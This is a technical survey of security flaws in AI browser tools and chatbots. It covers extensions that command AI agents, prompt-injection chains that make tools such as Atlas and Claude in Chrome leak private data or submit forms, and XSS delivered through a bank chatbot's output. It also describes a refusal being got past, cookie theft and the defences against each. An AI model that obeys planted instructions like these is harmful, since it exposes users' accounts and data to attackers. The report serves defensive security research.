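| Gemini in Chrome | Change web pages and traffic | Use the camera and microphone, and read local files |
| Claude Dispatch | Read and change claude.ai | Run code on the computer |

The ChatGPT demonstration added little to what an extension could do, because an extension on that page could already read the chats. An extension with access to every website would also gain little from controlling an agent on those sites, since it could already read the user's mail and click buttons. The agent would mainly save the attacker work, because one request in ordinary language could replace code written separately for each site.

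Chrome's permissions would normally keep an extension confined to claude.ai out of Gmail, but Claude can go there on its behalf. LayerX calls this privilege escalation, meaning a program gains powers nobody granted it. The Chrome and Dispatch cases go further, because permission to change web pages does not include the right to turn on a camera or install software.

LayerX's phrase "zero permissions" needs some qualification, because an extension that leaves its list of special permissions empty still has to declare the sites where its scripts run. Chrome normally warns the user about that access at installation, but the warning would mention only claude.ai, not email or files. LayerX also points out that tools that rate extensions by their permissions would rate this one low risk.

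Unit 42 has seen criminals buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send malicious updates to people who had already installed them. The criminals inherit the permissions those users granted, so an extension with modest permissions becomes a more valuable target if it can command an AI tool. LayerX reports that 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. LayerX, Koi and Forever Security all sell protection against risky extensions or AI agents, but the affected vendors' fixes and bounties support their main technical findings.

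### Checking who sent a command

An extension that takes commands from a website should compare the sender's full origin with the one it expects, as Anthropic's January repair does. The component that receives the message also has to make this check, and Arkose's old component did not. An exact comparison blocks other websites, but a script that an extension has injected into the expected site's page will still pass.

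LayerX therefore recommends authenticated messages, such as digitally signed requests. It also suggests accepting messages from named extensions rather than from a whole web origin. A signature helps only if the hostile script can neither obtain the key nor make the page sign a request. If the key is in the claude.ai page, a script in the same page may be able to do either. It is safer to create the command where other extensions cannot enter, such as the tool's own side panel, and let the website only open that panel.

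Verifying a real user gesture addresses the Manifold finding. Browsers set a click's `isTrusted` property to false when a script in the page created the click, so an extension can ignore those clicks. But the property does not prove that a person was present, because clicks made through Chrome's debugging interface count as trusted. A hostile script could also change the task that a real click starts, so the tool needs to connect the click to the exact command the user saw.

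A browser maker can stop extensions from altering its built-in assistant's trusted page when that page loads inside the privileged panel. An ordinary chatbot site has no equivalent protection, because the user has allowed the extension to change the site's pages.

Dispatch needed a check on the receiving computer. As Weizman argues, a signed-in web session does not prove that the user authorised a command. The session identifies the account, and every script that can act in the page shares that session. A confirmation shown by the desktop application would at least be outside the web page that the extension controls.

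## What can a hijacked tool do by writing to the page?

The damage an attacker's instruction can do depends on what the tool can do in the browser, whether the instruction comes from a web page or through the chat channel. The table ranks the usual actions roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Action | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Opening an address | A request to a server, carrying any data the tool put in the address |
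| Typing into a field | Text placed where the page's own scripts can read it |
| Clicking | Whatever the control does, such as sharing a file or deleting a message |
| Submitting a form | Data sent to a site as the user: a message, an order, a new delivery address |
| Running a script | All of these, plus access to nearly everything in the page |

The ranking is rough because the harm depends largely on the page. One click on a "Delete account" button can do more harm than filling in many forms.

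All five actions can also leak data. When a tool opens an address, the browser sends most of that address to the server. If the tool adds the user's name to the end of an address on the attacker's site and opens it, the attacker receives the name even if no such page exists. A tool that can read private pages and open links can therefore leak data even if it can't type or click. Typing alone can also leak data on a page that the attacker controls, because a script can read each letter as it appears.

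Limiting the tool to approved sites does not always stop data from leaking. Trail of Bits got data out of tools with such limits, because outsiders can sometimes observe domain-name lookups and search queries.

### Four paths for data

In its January 2026 article, Trail of Bits divides the surroundings of an AI browser tool into four zones: the conversation with the tool, the servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone), and the wider internet. It names four ways data can cross between zones when it shouldn't. "CTX" stands for the context, which is everything in the conversation that the model can see.

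| Label | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the conversation | The tool reads a page or PDF that an attacker wrote |
| CTX_IN | From the user's sites into the conversation | The tool opens the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the conversation into the user's sites or browser | The tool logs the user in, or adds to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT | From the conversation to the internet | The tool opens an address or changes a page |

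Trail of Bits includes DOM changes in the last row because they can cause requests indirectly. For example, if a tool inserts an image into a page, the browser sends a request to the server that hosts the image.

An injection alone can only distort what the tool tells the user. In one test, a planted document led a tool to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Leaking private data from another website takes three of the paths together:

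1. The user asks for a summary of a page containing the attacker's text (INJECTION).
2. The text sends the tool to a different site, where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the site returns a personal page, and the tool reads the user's name there (CTX_IN).
3. The tool puts the name into a web address and opens it (CTX_OUT).

Blocking any of the three steps prevents this leak. Trail of Bits compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, because instructions from one site cause requests to another with the user's cookies. In the AI version, the tool also reads the reply and passes it to the attacker, which the same-origin policy usually prevents in ordinary request forgery.

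A hijacked tool can take data from the same site that carries the attacker's instructions. Trail of Bits sent a user an Instagram direct message containing instructions for the tool. When the user asked for a summary of it, the tool collected contact names or parts of other messages. It could send these to the attacker through an outside request or, if it could type, through Instagram's own chat. The chat version stays on one site, so a rule against moving data between origins would not stop it.

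Another attack used an injection with REV_CTX_IN. A page contained a login link for the attacker's account, and the tool opened the link while summarising the page. This leaked nothing at that point, but it signed the user in to the attacker's account without their knowledge, and they might later enter private information there.

Trail of Bits does not name the products it attacked, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, and it gives no success rates. It proposes extending the same-origin policy to AI agents.

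### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner name the products they studied. They asked three groups of questions about each tool: which content it reads, whether it reads and enters text or takes other actions, and what it remembers between pages.

The researchers made small test pages about a person called Alice. An outer page said that Alice likes cats, and a frame from another domain said that she likes horses. They asked each tool which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the tool had read the frame. Another page named animals in a hidden element, in text further down the page and in text that changed with the user's cookie. They tested reading and typing on a page with an ordinary text field and a password field.

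The researchers recorded that a tool did something if it did so once, and they tried at least three times in new chats before recording a "No" in the table. A "No" can mean that the tool lacked the ability or that the model declined to use it.

| Tool | Reads frames from other origins | Reads typed text | Reads masked passwords | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Runs its own scripts |
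|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Atlas, normal mode | No | Yes | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No | No | No | No |
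| Firefox | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The tools that read frames from other origins are the same ones that typed on request without first asking to switch modes. Each could therefore collect private data and write it somewhere else. Brave Leo, Copilot and Firefox's assistant did neither in these tests.

The "page asks" column shows the results of a test that made the attack easy. The page contained an instruction to enter a word in each field, and the researchers told each tool to take any actions the page specified. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute the refusals to the models' training, but they caution that a more sophisticated instruction might succeed.

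Some limits on reading frames were more stable than others. Firefox's assistant received only a fixed prompt that the user could see in the chat window, so no wording on the page could make it read a frame. Atlas in normal mode sometimes included framed text in early trials but never in the final ones. This suggests the limit may come from the model's behaviour, which an update could change.

### Theft through a form that submits itself

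The attack on Atlas described at the start of this report combines reading across origins with typing. Atlas copied private text from a frame into the attacker's form, and the page's own code submitted it, so Atlas never had to press a submit button. An approval step just before submission would have come too late, because the data was already in a page the attacker controlled.

This version works only if the private site allows framing and the browser sends the user's cookies to the framed site. A strict SameSite setting or a block on third-party cookies stops the browser from sending them. In the reverse version, a hostile frame steals data from the page around it. That data could include text the user had typed into the page and, in some tools, a masked password.

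The researchers found the same combination of abilities in Gemini, Claude and Comet, but did not find a planted instruction that worked on them, though they hadn't set out to develop sophisticated ones. Even the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, so it shows what happens once the model follows the instruction but gives little evidence of how often an attacker could make it do so. Others have since found injections that work on Claude. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an attack from the Black Hat conference in August 2026 in which a request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail and share their Google Drive.

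### Forged actions and false memories

A hostile site can also use the tool to change something on another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery. The planted text might tell the tool to fill in and submit a form in another frame or on another website. The usual check against request forgery doesn't help, because the tool uses the target site's own form.

The demonstration used Claude in Chrome. A frame from one origin contained an instruction to change the page around it, which had a different origin. Claude asked for confirmation, and the researchers gave it. Claude then ran JavaScript that added the words "Summary Done!" to the outer page. The same-origin policy did not stop an instruction in one origin from leading to a change in another, but this was not a working injection, because Claude acted only after the user had approved.

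Another possible attack needs no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering questions about a new page. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from different pages. A false statement on one of those pages might have ended up in the list too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site with a false telephone number for the user's bank. The tool might identify the site as fraudulent during the visit, but later give the number as genuine because it no longer connects the number with the site.

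The researchers found most of the abilities in the table by making requests as the user, so those results do not depend on a working injection either. Only the theft of data from Atlas required the model to act on the attacker's text.

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press.

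OpenAI was treating the injection as the vulnerability, while the researchers were asking what protects the user after an injection succeeds. That protection matters because no vendor can promise that its model will resist every attack.

The paper recommends that users avoid AI browser tools for now. In an FAQ updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, particularly with Claude in Chrome because it can run scripts. Since these tests, Anthropic has added a classifier that compares actions with the user's original request before Claude carries them out, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

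### What running a script adds

A model with a script-execution tool can do things it couldn't do by clicking and typing, such as read fields that the page doesn't display, change where a form sends its data, or request other pages from the same site in the background. The browser attaches the user's cookies to those requests, even if the script can't read the cookies.

An attacker normally needs an XSS flaw in a website to run a script with that site's privileges. Claude in Chrome's tool removes that requirement because it runs JavaScript in whatever page is open. Zenity Labs describe the result as "XSS as-a-service", and later used the tool in a full account takeover. Each script has the privileges of only one page, but the tool can open another site and run a script there too. The main limits are that the tool can act only on sites the user allows, and that Anthropic blocks sensitive sites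 such as banks.

The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this because browsers give extensions separate permissions. An extension needs permission for a page's address to run a script in that page, according to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.scripting*. The extension can then inject its script into every frame in the tab that its permissions cover. Claude in Chrome has permission for all domains, so it can reach frames that the surrounding page cannot.

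### Where the script runs and which policy applies

A site's Content Security Policy limits which scripts the browser may run, but whether it stops such a script depends on how the tool runs the code.

Chrome normally runs an extension's scripts in an "isolated world", where they share the page's DOM but not its JavaScript variables. A script there can read a text box or change a button, but it can't directly use a value that the site's code keeps in a variable. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* states that these scripts follow their own policy instead of the page's. That policy forbids loading outside scripts and using `eval`, a function that runs text as code.

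An extension can instead run a script in the "main world", together with the site's own code. The script can then access the page's variables, and the page's policy applies to it.

Neither option is well suited to code that a model has just written. Under Manifest V3, Chrome's current rules for extensions, the normal injection command accepts a file or function from the extension but not a string of new code. There are two ways around this restriction:

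- **User scripts.** Chrome has a separate interface for scripts supplied by the user, which accepts code as text. Chrome for Developers lists an execution environment for these scripts that is exempt from the page's Content Security Policy.
- **The debugger.** An extension with the "debugger" permission can use Chrome's debugging protocol. Chrome DevTools Protocol's *Runtime Domain* describes a command that evaluates an expression on the page's global object, which holds the variables and functions available throughout the page. Avdieiev (2024), in *Execution of external logic with CDP in Manifest V3*, reported that this command still ran outside code after the normal methods had stopped doing so.

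Anthropic lists the debugger permission among those that Claude in Chrome needs. By default, the debugger's `Runtime.evaluate` command can use `eval` even when the page's content security policy (CSP) forbids it, according to Scrapfly's copy of the protocol reference. Chromium's developers allowed this on purpose because automation programs such as ChromeDriver relied on it, according to kozy's code change, *Bring back bypassing CSP for eval in Runtime.evaluate*.

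Other products differ. *Page.setBypassCSP() method* describes a setting in Puppeteer, a library for automating browsers, that bypasses a page's policy altogether. Mozilla developer jdescottes reports in *script.evaluate and script.callFunction should bypass CSP* that Firefox still enforced the ban on `eval` for code sent through one of its automation protocols. The title shows that jdescottes considered this a defect to fix, because it gets in the way of legitimate automation.

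A website therefore can't rely on its Content Security Policy to block a tool's scripts. The policy's other rules still apply despite the exception for `eval`, so they may stop a script in the main world from contacting the attacker's server from the page. But the browser returns the script's result to the extension. If the extension passes that result to the model, a hijacked tool can open a different page, where the first site's policy doesn't apply, and type the data there.

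### When the page changes before the click

A tool can also write to the wrong place even if the model has not followed any planted text, because the page may change after the tool reads it and before it acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay in an agent that controlled an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots and clicks. Over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

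Xu then tested three attacks that each changed the screen one second after the agent took its screenshot. The first covered the whole screen with a new window. The second prepared a hidden window and brought it to the front over a shop's "Place Order" button. The third activated a transparent layer in the web page, so that the page looked identical but sent the order form to a different address. The table gives the share of 45 trials in which each attack redirected the agent's click.

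| Change to the screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window covering the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had placed the hidden window where Claude usually clicked, and Qwen clicked slightly lower, so Qwen's 0% does not show that it noticed the attack. Newer models have replaced all three, but better reasoning alone would not solve the problem, because the model had chosen correctly for the screen it saw. A faster model would leave less time for the screen to change before the click.

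Xu also tested a defence that takes a new screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if the screen has changed. It stopped the two window attacks in all but one trial and added less than a tenth of a second. It almost never stopped the transparent layer, because nothing visible changed. The check raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but a busy website might cause many, because the check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change. On the 1,920 by 1,080 screen, that is about the area of a square 64 pixels wide, which an animated advert could easily exceed.

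The attacker in Xu's study already has a malicious extension on the user's computer or can run programs there, and could do much of this damage without an AI tool. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ordinary situation in which only the web page changes. The attacker controls a site that the agent visits and does not need prompt injection or access to the user's computer. Some of these changes happen without an attacker. On the Forbes home page, for example, a late-loading advert could cover the place where an agent was about to click.

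The researchers ran ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten failed in at least one of three kinds of situation:

- **The layout changes.** A subscription box appears over the link the agent meant to click. Seven agents clicked the wrong thing. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use did not, because they select an element in the page instead of a position on the screen.
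- **The information changes.** The user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is deciding, and the agent buys it anyway. All ten agents failed here, since the button was still the right one.
- **Time runs out.** A one-time login code expires before the agent enters it. All ten failed here too, although the usual result is a task that never finishes, not a harmful action.

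Selecting elements is therefore safer than clicking on coordinates, but it doesn't help when the button's meaning has changed. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages might change didn't help either.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with code that watches the DOM and layout while the model is working, and cancels the action and alerts the user if anything relevant changes. They added it to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed all 14 cases, and none of the failures recurred in ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which the page could still change unnoticed.

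Those results count a cancelled action as a success, so they don't show how often the agent finished its task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as an advert refreshing, can cause unnecessary interruptions. They suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by accepting an action together with a condition, such as that the button's identity and position haven't changed. The browser would then click only if the condition still held.

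## When does the AI's own output run as code in the page?

Even a chatbot with no tools can expose its users to cross-site scripting (XSS) if the application inserts the chatbot's answers into the page as HTML. The attacker then only has to get the model to repeat text that contains malicious code.

The usual name for this fault comes from *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance. An application has the fault when it passes a model's output to other software without enough checking or cleaning. The result may be a harmful database query or server command, but in a browser it is usually cross-site scripting (XSS).

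### From a stranger's text to a running script

The attack passes through five steps:

1. An attacker puts text somewhere the application will read it, such as an invoice, an email or a web page.
2. The user asks a question, and the application gives the model that text along with the question.
3. The model repeats some of the text in its answer.
4. The application passes the answer to the browser's HTML parser, which turns any tags into elements of the page.
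5. If one of those elements contains code, the browser can run it with the page's origin.

The fourth step is where the application's developer can break the chain most reliably. Suppose someone has named a payee `<b>Alder Ltd</b>`, and the model repeats the name. A developer can insert the answer in either of these ways:

```
box.textContent = answer;  // shows: Added <b>Alder Ltd</b>
box.innerHTML = answer;    // shows: Added Alder Ltd, in bold
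```

Bold text is harmless, but the second line also accepts more dangerous tags. Browsers do not run a `<script>` tag inserted through `innerHTML`, but they do run event handlers on elements such as images. A filter that removes only script tags therefore leaves the page open to attack.

Developers often insert answers as HTML because they want headings, tables and links. Models usually write these in Markdown, a shorthand that the application converts to HTML. Some converters also pass through any HTML already in the answer, as cloudstreet-dev warns in a guide.

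### The bank's chatbot

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes this fault at the unnamed bank that the security company uses. The bank's chatbot could look up customers' data and carry out tasks such as adding a payee. A researcher asked it to add a payee whose name contained an HTML image tag, and a broken image appeared in the reply. A filter blocked one attempt to include code, but another got through. The code was running in the bank's page within two minutes of the researcher first using the chatbot.

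The researchers then made the page load a longer script from an outside server. The script sent requests to the bank as the logged-in customer, read the reply and sent it to another outside server. In the test, it fetched only the customer's email address. The script used the customer's existing session, so it didn't need to steal a password or cookie.

The bank had no Content Security Policy to stop the page from loading outside scripts or sending data elsewhere. Positive Security believes multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

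In the attack described so far, the attacker has to persuade customers to paste hostile text into the chat. The researchers found two ways to deliver the text without the customer's help.

The first was a PDF invoice with white text on a white background, which contained the code and instructions that led the model to repeat it. When a customer uploaded the file and asked the chatbot to add the payee named in it, the code ran. Businesses often receive invoices from strangers, so this was an ordinary use of the chatbot.

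The second was the reference attached to a bank transfer. Anyone who knows a customer's account details can send a small payment, and its reference then appears in the customer's records. The chatbot reads these references when the customer asks about recent transactions.

Payment references in SEPA, the euro payment system, are limited to 140 characters and can't include the angle brackets that HTML tags need. The researchers wrote the forbidden characters in a substitute form, split the text across two payments of one cent each, and included an instruction for the model to reassemble it. The model restored the HTML, and the bank's page ran the code.

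Positive Security says that asking the chatbot to list the month's transactions can trigger the attack. In the recorded demonstration, however, the researchers repeated some of the attack's instructions in their own request. They were using their company's real account on a live banking system and were wary of sending many hostile payments or triggering too many refusals. The recording therefore shows that code can arrive through payments and run, but not that a customer's ordinary question would be enough to trigger it. The invoice attack is better evidence of a remote attack because all the hostile text was in the file.

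The chatbot also automatically forwarded one of the test conversations to one of the bank's human support agents. If the agent's software displayed HTML too, the script could have run with the agent's access, but the researchers didn't test this.

They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. Two days later they had heard nothing, so they wrote again. The bank replied within ten minutes and said about two and a half hours later that the problem should be fixed. In a quick retest that afternoon, the chatbot's answers always seemed to appear as plain text.

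The bank had at first classified the flaw as one that affected only the user who typed the prompt. The researchers explained that the chatbot also read customers' invoices and payment references, which other people write, so their text could also trigger the flaw. The bank accepted this explanation.

### Why the model makes XSS harder to prevent

With ordinary XSS, the attacker's text has to survive every filter and character limit on its way to the page. So a page that only displayed a SEPA reference would be very unlikely to run code from it, even if the page was carelessly written. The bank's model removed that accidental protection because it could follow an instruction to decode the text.

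Hensitskyi (2026), in *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models*, found a similar problem in a document editor with an AI agent. The editor safely displayed some JavaScript as plain text. When asked to work on the document, the agent copied the text into a "Proposed changes" panel as working code, after the application's usual cleaning step. The agent refused at first, but Hensitskyi got past the refusals. The script then read a session identifier from local storage, where sites keep data in the browser, and sent it to an outside server. Hensitskyi typed the prompts himself but suggests that an attacker could persuade a user to load a document containing them.

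In both cases, the dangerous version of the text did not exist until the model wrote it, so applications need to check the model's output as well as the original text.

A single test that shows the tags as plain characters doesn't prove that the page is safe. The bank's chatbot sometimes returned the same kind of text as live HTML and sometimes with the tags made harmless, particularly when the text was complicated.

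### From a chat to an administrator's account

The security company Quarkslab found a more damaging combination during a simulated attack on a client's live system. To protect the client's identity, it rebuilt the flaws in a fictional medical assistant. The attack depended on three mistakes:

- The page displayed the model's answers as HTML and lacked an adequate Content Security Policy, so a script could run in the chat.
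- The site kept the user's login token in a cookie without HttpOnly, so the script could read it. The cookie also lacked the Secure and SameSite settings.
- Each chat had a predictable address, and the server showed it to any logged-in user without checking who owned it.

The first mistake alone let the researchers attack only their own session. The third let them reach other people, although the site had no visible button for sharing a chat. They could put the script in one of their chats and send the chat's address to a colleague with more access. When the colleague opened it, the script sent the colleague's token to the researchers, who could then log in as the colleague from another machine. If an administrator opened the chat, the researchers could take over the whole platform.

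This attack stole a cookie, whereas the bank attack worked from inside the customer's browser. The HttpOnly cookie flag would have hidden the token from the script, but the script could still have acted as the administrator while the page was open.

### Leaks that need no script

An image's address can carry private data to an attacker's server, just as a web address that a tool opens can. Browsers usually load images automatically, so the data leaks as soon as such an image appears in the model's answer.

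Quarkslab found this problem in the medical assistant before finding the way to run scripts. A hostile prompt could make the model add a summary of the patient's records to an image address. The victim would have had to submit that prompt, for example after someone tricked them into pasting it.

The technique has been public for several years. The security blog Embrace The Red reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft restricted images in Bing Chat with a Content Security Policy that May, while OpenAI showed little interest at first.

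OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how addresses are checked before ChatGPT opens them. According to OpenAI, when the check detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

Loading an image can reveal information about the user even if the image's address contains no private data. In *ChatGPhish*, researchers at the identity security company Permiso added instructions to a web page and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT's answer included an image from a server they controlled. When the browser loaded the image, they learned the user's IP address, the type of browser and the time the answer appeared, but they did not obtain the conversation. They had chosen the whole address in advance, so a check for private data would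 have no reason to block it.

The same method put a false security alert in the answer, with a link or QR code to the attacker's site. Permiso reported this in April 2026. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the first report and later marked a revised version as a duplicate. Permiso's timeline, which ends with publication on 29 May, lists no fix.

Restricting images to trusted servers can also fail, as it did in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when a user clicked a link to Copilot's search page. The link contained a prompt that made Copilot search the user's email and put a message's title in an image address. Titles can contain login codes, so leaking even one title could help an attacker enter another account.

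Two safeguards should have stopped the attack. Microsoft turned HTML in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. The page displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser requested the image before then. The page's Content Security Policy allowed images only from certain servers, but Bing was one of them, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address. Copilot put the attacker's address inside a Bing address, and Bing passed the data on to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

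The email application Superhuman had a similar gap. Its policy allowed images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. Willison reports that a hostile email exploited this gap in January 2026 to send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix.

OWASP's August 2026 list of risks now includes applications that automatically fetch resources named in a model's answer. It still moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti, which sells security testing, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a practitioner vote and one-quarter to recorded incidents, so it does not measure how often the fault occurs.

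### Repairs and their gaps

The table shows what the main repairs do if the developer applies them correctly.

| Repair | Stops scripts in the page | Stops automatic image leaks | Stops false messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text or correct encoding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sanitizing after Markdown conversion | Yes | If it removes outside images | No |
| Trusted Types | If the site's rules sanitize the HTML | If those rules remove outside images | No |
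| Strict Content Security Policy | Usually | If it also restricts images | No |
| Sandboxed frame on another origin | Keeps them out of the main page | If the frame also restricts images | No |

None of them makes the model's words trustworthy. Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents, showed this at a different bank. It sent two cents to a customer's account with a payment reference that looked enough like transaction data to pass the bank's filters. When the customer asked about recent payments, the assistant displayed a false request to log in again, an attack that would have worked even in plain text.

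The simplest way to keep the AI's answer from running as code is to insert it with `textContent`, but this removes formatting. Encoding does the same for text that has to pass through HTML. For example, it changes `<` to `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` instead of treating it as the start of a tag.

OWASP recommends choosing the encoding according to where the text will go. HTML encoding makes a name safe to display in a paragraph, but a link address beginning with `javascript:` can still run code after encoding because it doesn't need angle brackets. The application therefore also has to check what kind of address it is.

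A site that displays formatted answers can convert the Markdown to HTML and then use a library such as DOMPurify to remove scripts and event handlers. Sanitizing has to come after the conversion because the conversion can create new tags. If the page displays an answer while the model is still writing it, the application has to sanitize each version before the browser renders it. Varonis recommended this after the Copilot leak.

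Sanitizers usually leave ordinary images and links in place, so a developer has to restrict those separately. Sanitizers can also fail if the browser interprets the cleaned HTML differently than they did. UnveilTech's *Trusted Types* says this problem has repeatedly caused vulnerabilities in DOMPurify.

On a large site, one forgotten use of `innerHTML` can let injected code run even if the rest of the site handles text safely. Trusted Types makes the browser reject ordinary text at `innerHTML` and other properties and functions that could run it as code. The text must first pass through a function the developer has approved, which normally sanitizes it. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API*, all the main browsers have supported this since February 2026.

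Under Trusted Types, the browser checks that the text passed through an approved function, but not that the function made the text safe. A function that returns its input unchanged therefore satisfies the rule without providing any protection. Trusted Types also doesn't check HTML that the server puts into the page before sending it.

**Content Security Policy.** Rules for a chatbot might look like this:

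```
script-src 'nonce-[new random value]';
img-src 'self';
connect-src 'self';
```

The first rule allows only scripts marked with a nonce, a random value that the server creates for each response and that an attacker can't predict. It also blocks event handlers written into HTML, which the bank researchers used to start their code. The other two rules limit images and background requests to the site's own origin.

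Weichselbaum's *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)* recommends nonces over lists of trusted script servers, because attackers can often bypass such lists. A nonce does not help if the attacker can change the contents of a script that already has one. The guide's basic policy also has no rule for images, so a site that follows it correctly could still leak data through them.

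Many sites with a policy don't meet that standard. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* examined 170,057 policies in June 2026 and found that 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline`, which normally permits scripts and event handlers written directly into the page. Only 24.7% used nonces, and 0.2% required Trusted Types. HTTP Archive's *Security*, part of a 2025 survey of the web, found `unsafe-inline` in 92% of policies, counting only those with a rule for scripts. Both figures somewhat overstate the danger, because modern browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when the same rule contains a nonce.

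Adding a strict policy to an existing site can be difficult because it blocks the site's own scripts until developers mark or rewrite them.

Some products need to run the model's code, for example to display a chart or a small application. They can put the code in a frame with the `sandbox` attribute, which disables most of what a page can normally do. The developer can allow scripts and still give the frame its own origin, so the same-origin policy stops the code from accessing the chat page.

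A common mistake is to set both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` on a sandboxed frame whose page comes from the chat's own origin. A2UI, a project for building interfaces with AI agents, warns that a script in such a frame can reach the surrounding page and remove the sandbox. The specification for MCP Apps, which lets outside tools display interactive pages in a chat, requires hosts to use sandboxed frames and block connections that an app hasn't declared. On the web, it also requires an intermediate frame from a different origin, according to MCP Directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026*.

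Code in the frame can still misuse any data the application gives it, display a convincing fake login form, or send messages to the chat page. The chat page has to treat those messages as untrusted. If it inserts one into its own DOM as HTML, code in the message can run in the chat page, outside the frame.

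## Can the tool expose session cookies?

An AI browser tool can expose a session cookie's value, depending on the site's settings and on what the tool's software lets the model read. But attackers often don't need the value, because a hijacked tool already works inside the user's session. If the tool can also read the user's email, it can help an attacker log in from somewhere else.

### Three routes into an account

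The earlier examples include cookie theft, such as Quarkslab's attack through a chatbot's answer, and session riding, such as the messages Atlas sent to a user's WhatsApp contacts.

An attacker can also get a new session by starting to log in to the victim's account from their own machine. The website emails the victim a code or link, which the hijacked tool reads and sends to the attacker. The attacker uses it to finish logging in, and the website gives them a new session cookie. Brave's researchers used this method to get into a Perplexity account through Comet.

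Only cookie theft requires the value of the victim's cookie.

| | Cookie theft | Session riding | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The cookie's value | Control of the tool while the user is logged in | A login code or link, usually from the user's inbox |
| Where the requests come from | The attacker's machine | The user's browser | The attacker's machine |
| What ends the access | The cookie expires or the server cancels the session | The user stops the tool or logs out | The server cancels the attacker's new session |

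Logging out in the user's own browser doesn't normally end a fresh session, because the website treats that session as a separate login. To end it, the user has to find it in the account's list of active sessions or use an option that logs out every device.

### Where login secrets sit

Browsers also keep login secrets in places besides cookies. The table shows which kinds of software can read cookies and each of these other places. It assumes that the extension has Chrome's "cookies" permission and access to the site, but no other permissions.

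| Where the secret is | Script in the page | Extension with cookie permission | Debugging protocol | Automation framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HttpOnly cookie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cookie without HttpOnly | Yes, if the cookie covers that page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local storage | Yes, for its own origin | No, unless it can also run a script in the page | Yes | Yes |
| Web addresses and request logs | Its own address and many of those the page loads | Not through the cookie permission | Yes | Yes |
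| Saved browser profile | No | Not the files | Not the files, but the cookies once the browser loads them | Yes, if it can start a browser with that profile |

HttpOnly only stops scripts in web pages from reading a cookie. Chrome's cookie interface for extensions returns HttpOnly cookies along with the others, and so do the cookie functions in automation libraries such as Playwright and Puppeteer. Playwright can also save cookies and local storage to a file so that its next run starts logged in. Anyone who copies that file may be able to use the sessions in it.

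A saved profile is the folder where a browser keeps a user's cookies, history and settings. Malware on the computer can read the files in this folder or take cookies from the browser's memory. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) concludes that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system.

The table describes what the software can read, but the model receives only what the software's tools return. Claude in Chrome, for example, has permission to use Chrome's debugging protocol, but the model can't see HttpOnly cookies unless one of the extension's tools returns them. A script that the model writes runs in the page, so it can't read HttpOnly cookies. A framework that lets the model write commands for the framework itself is riskier, because those commands may be able to fetch every cookie.

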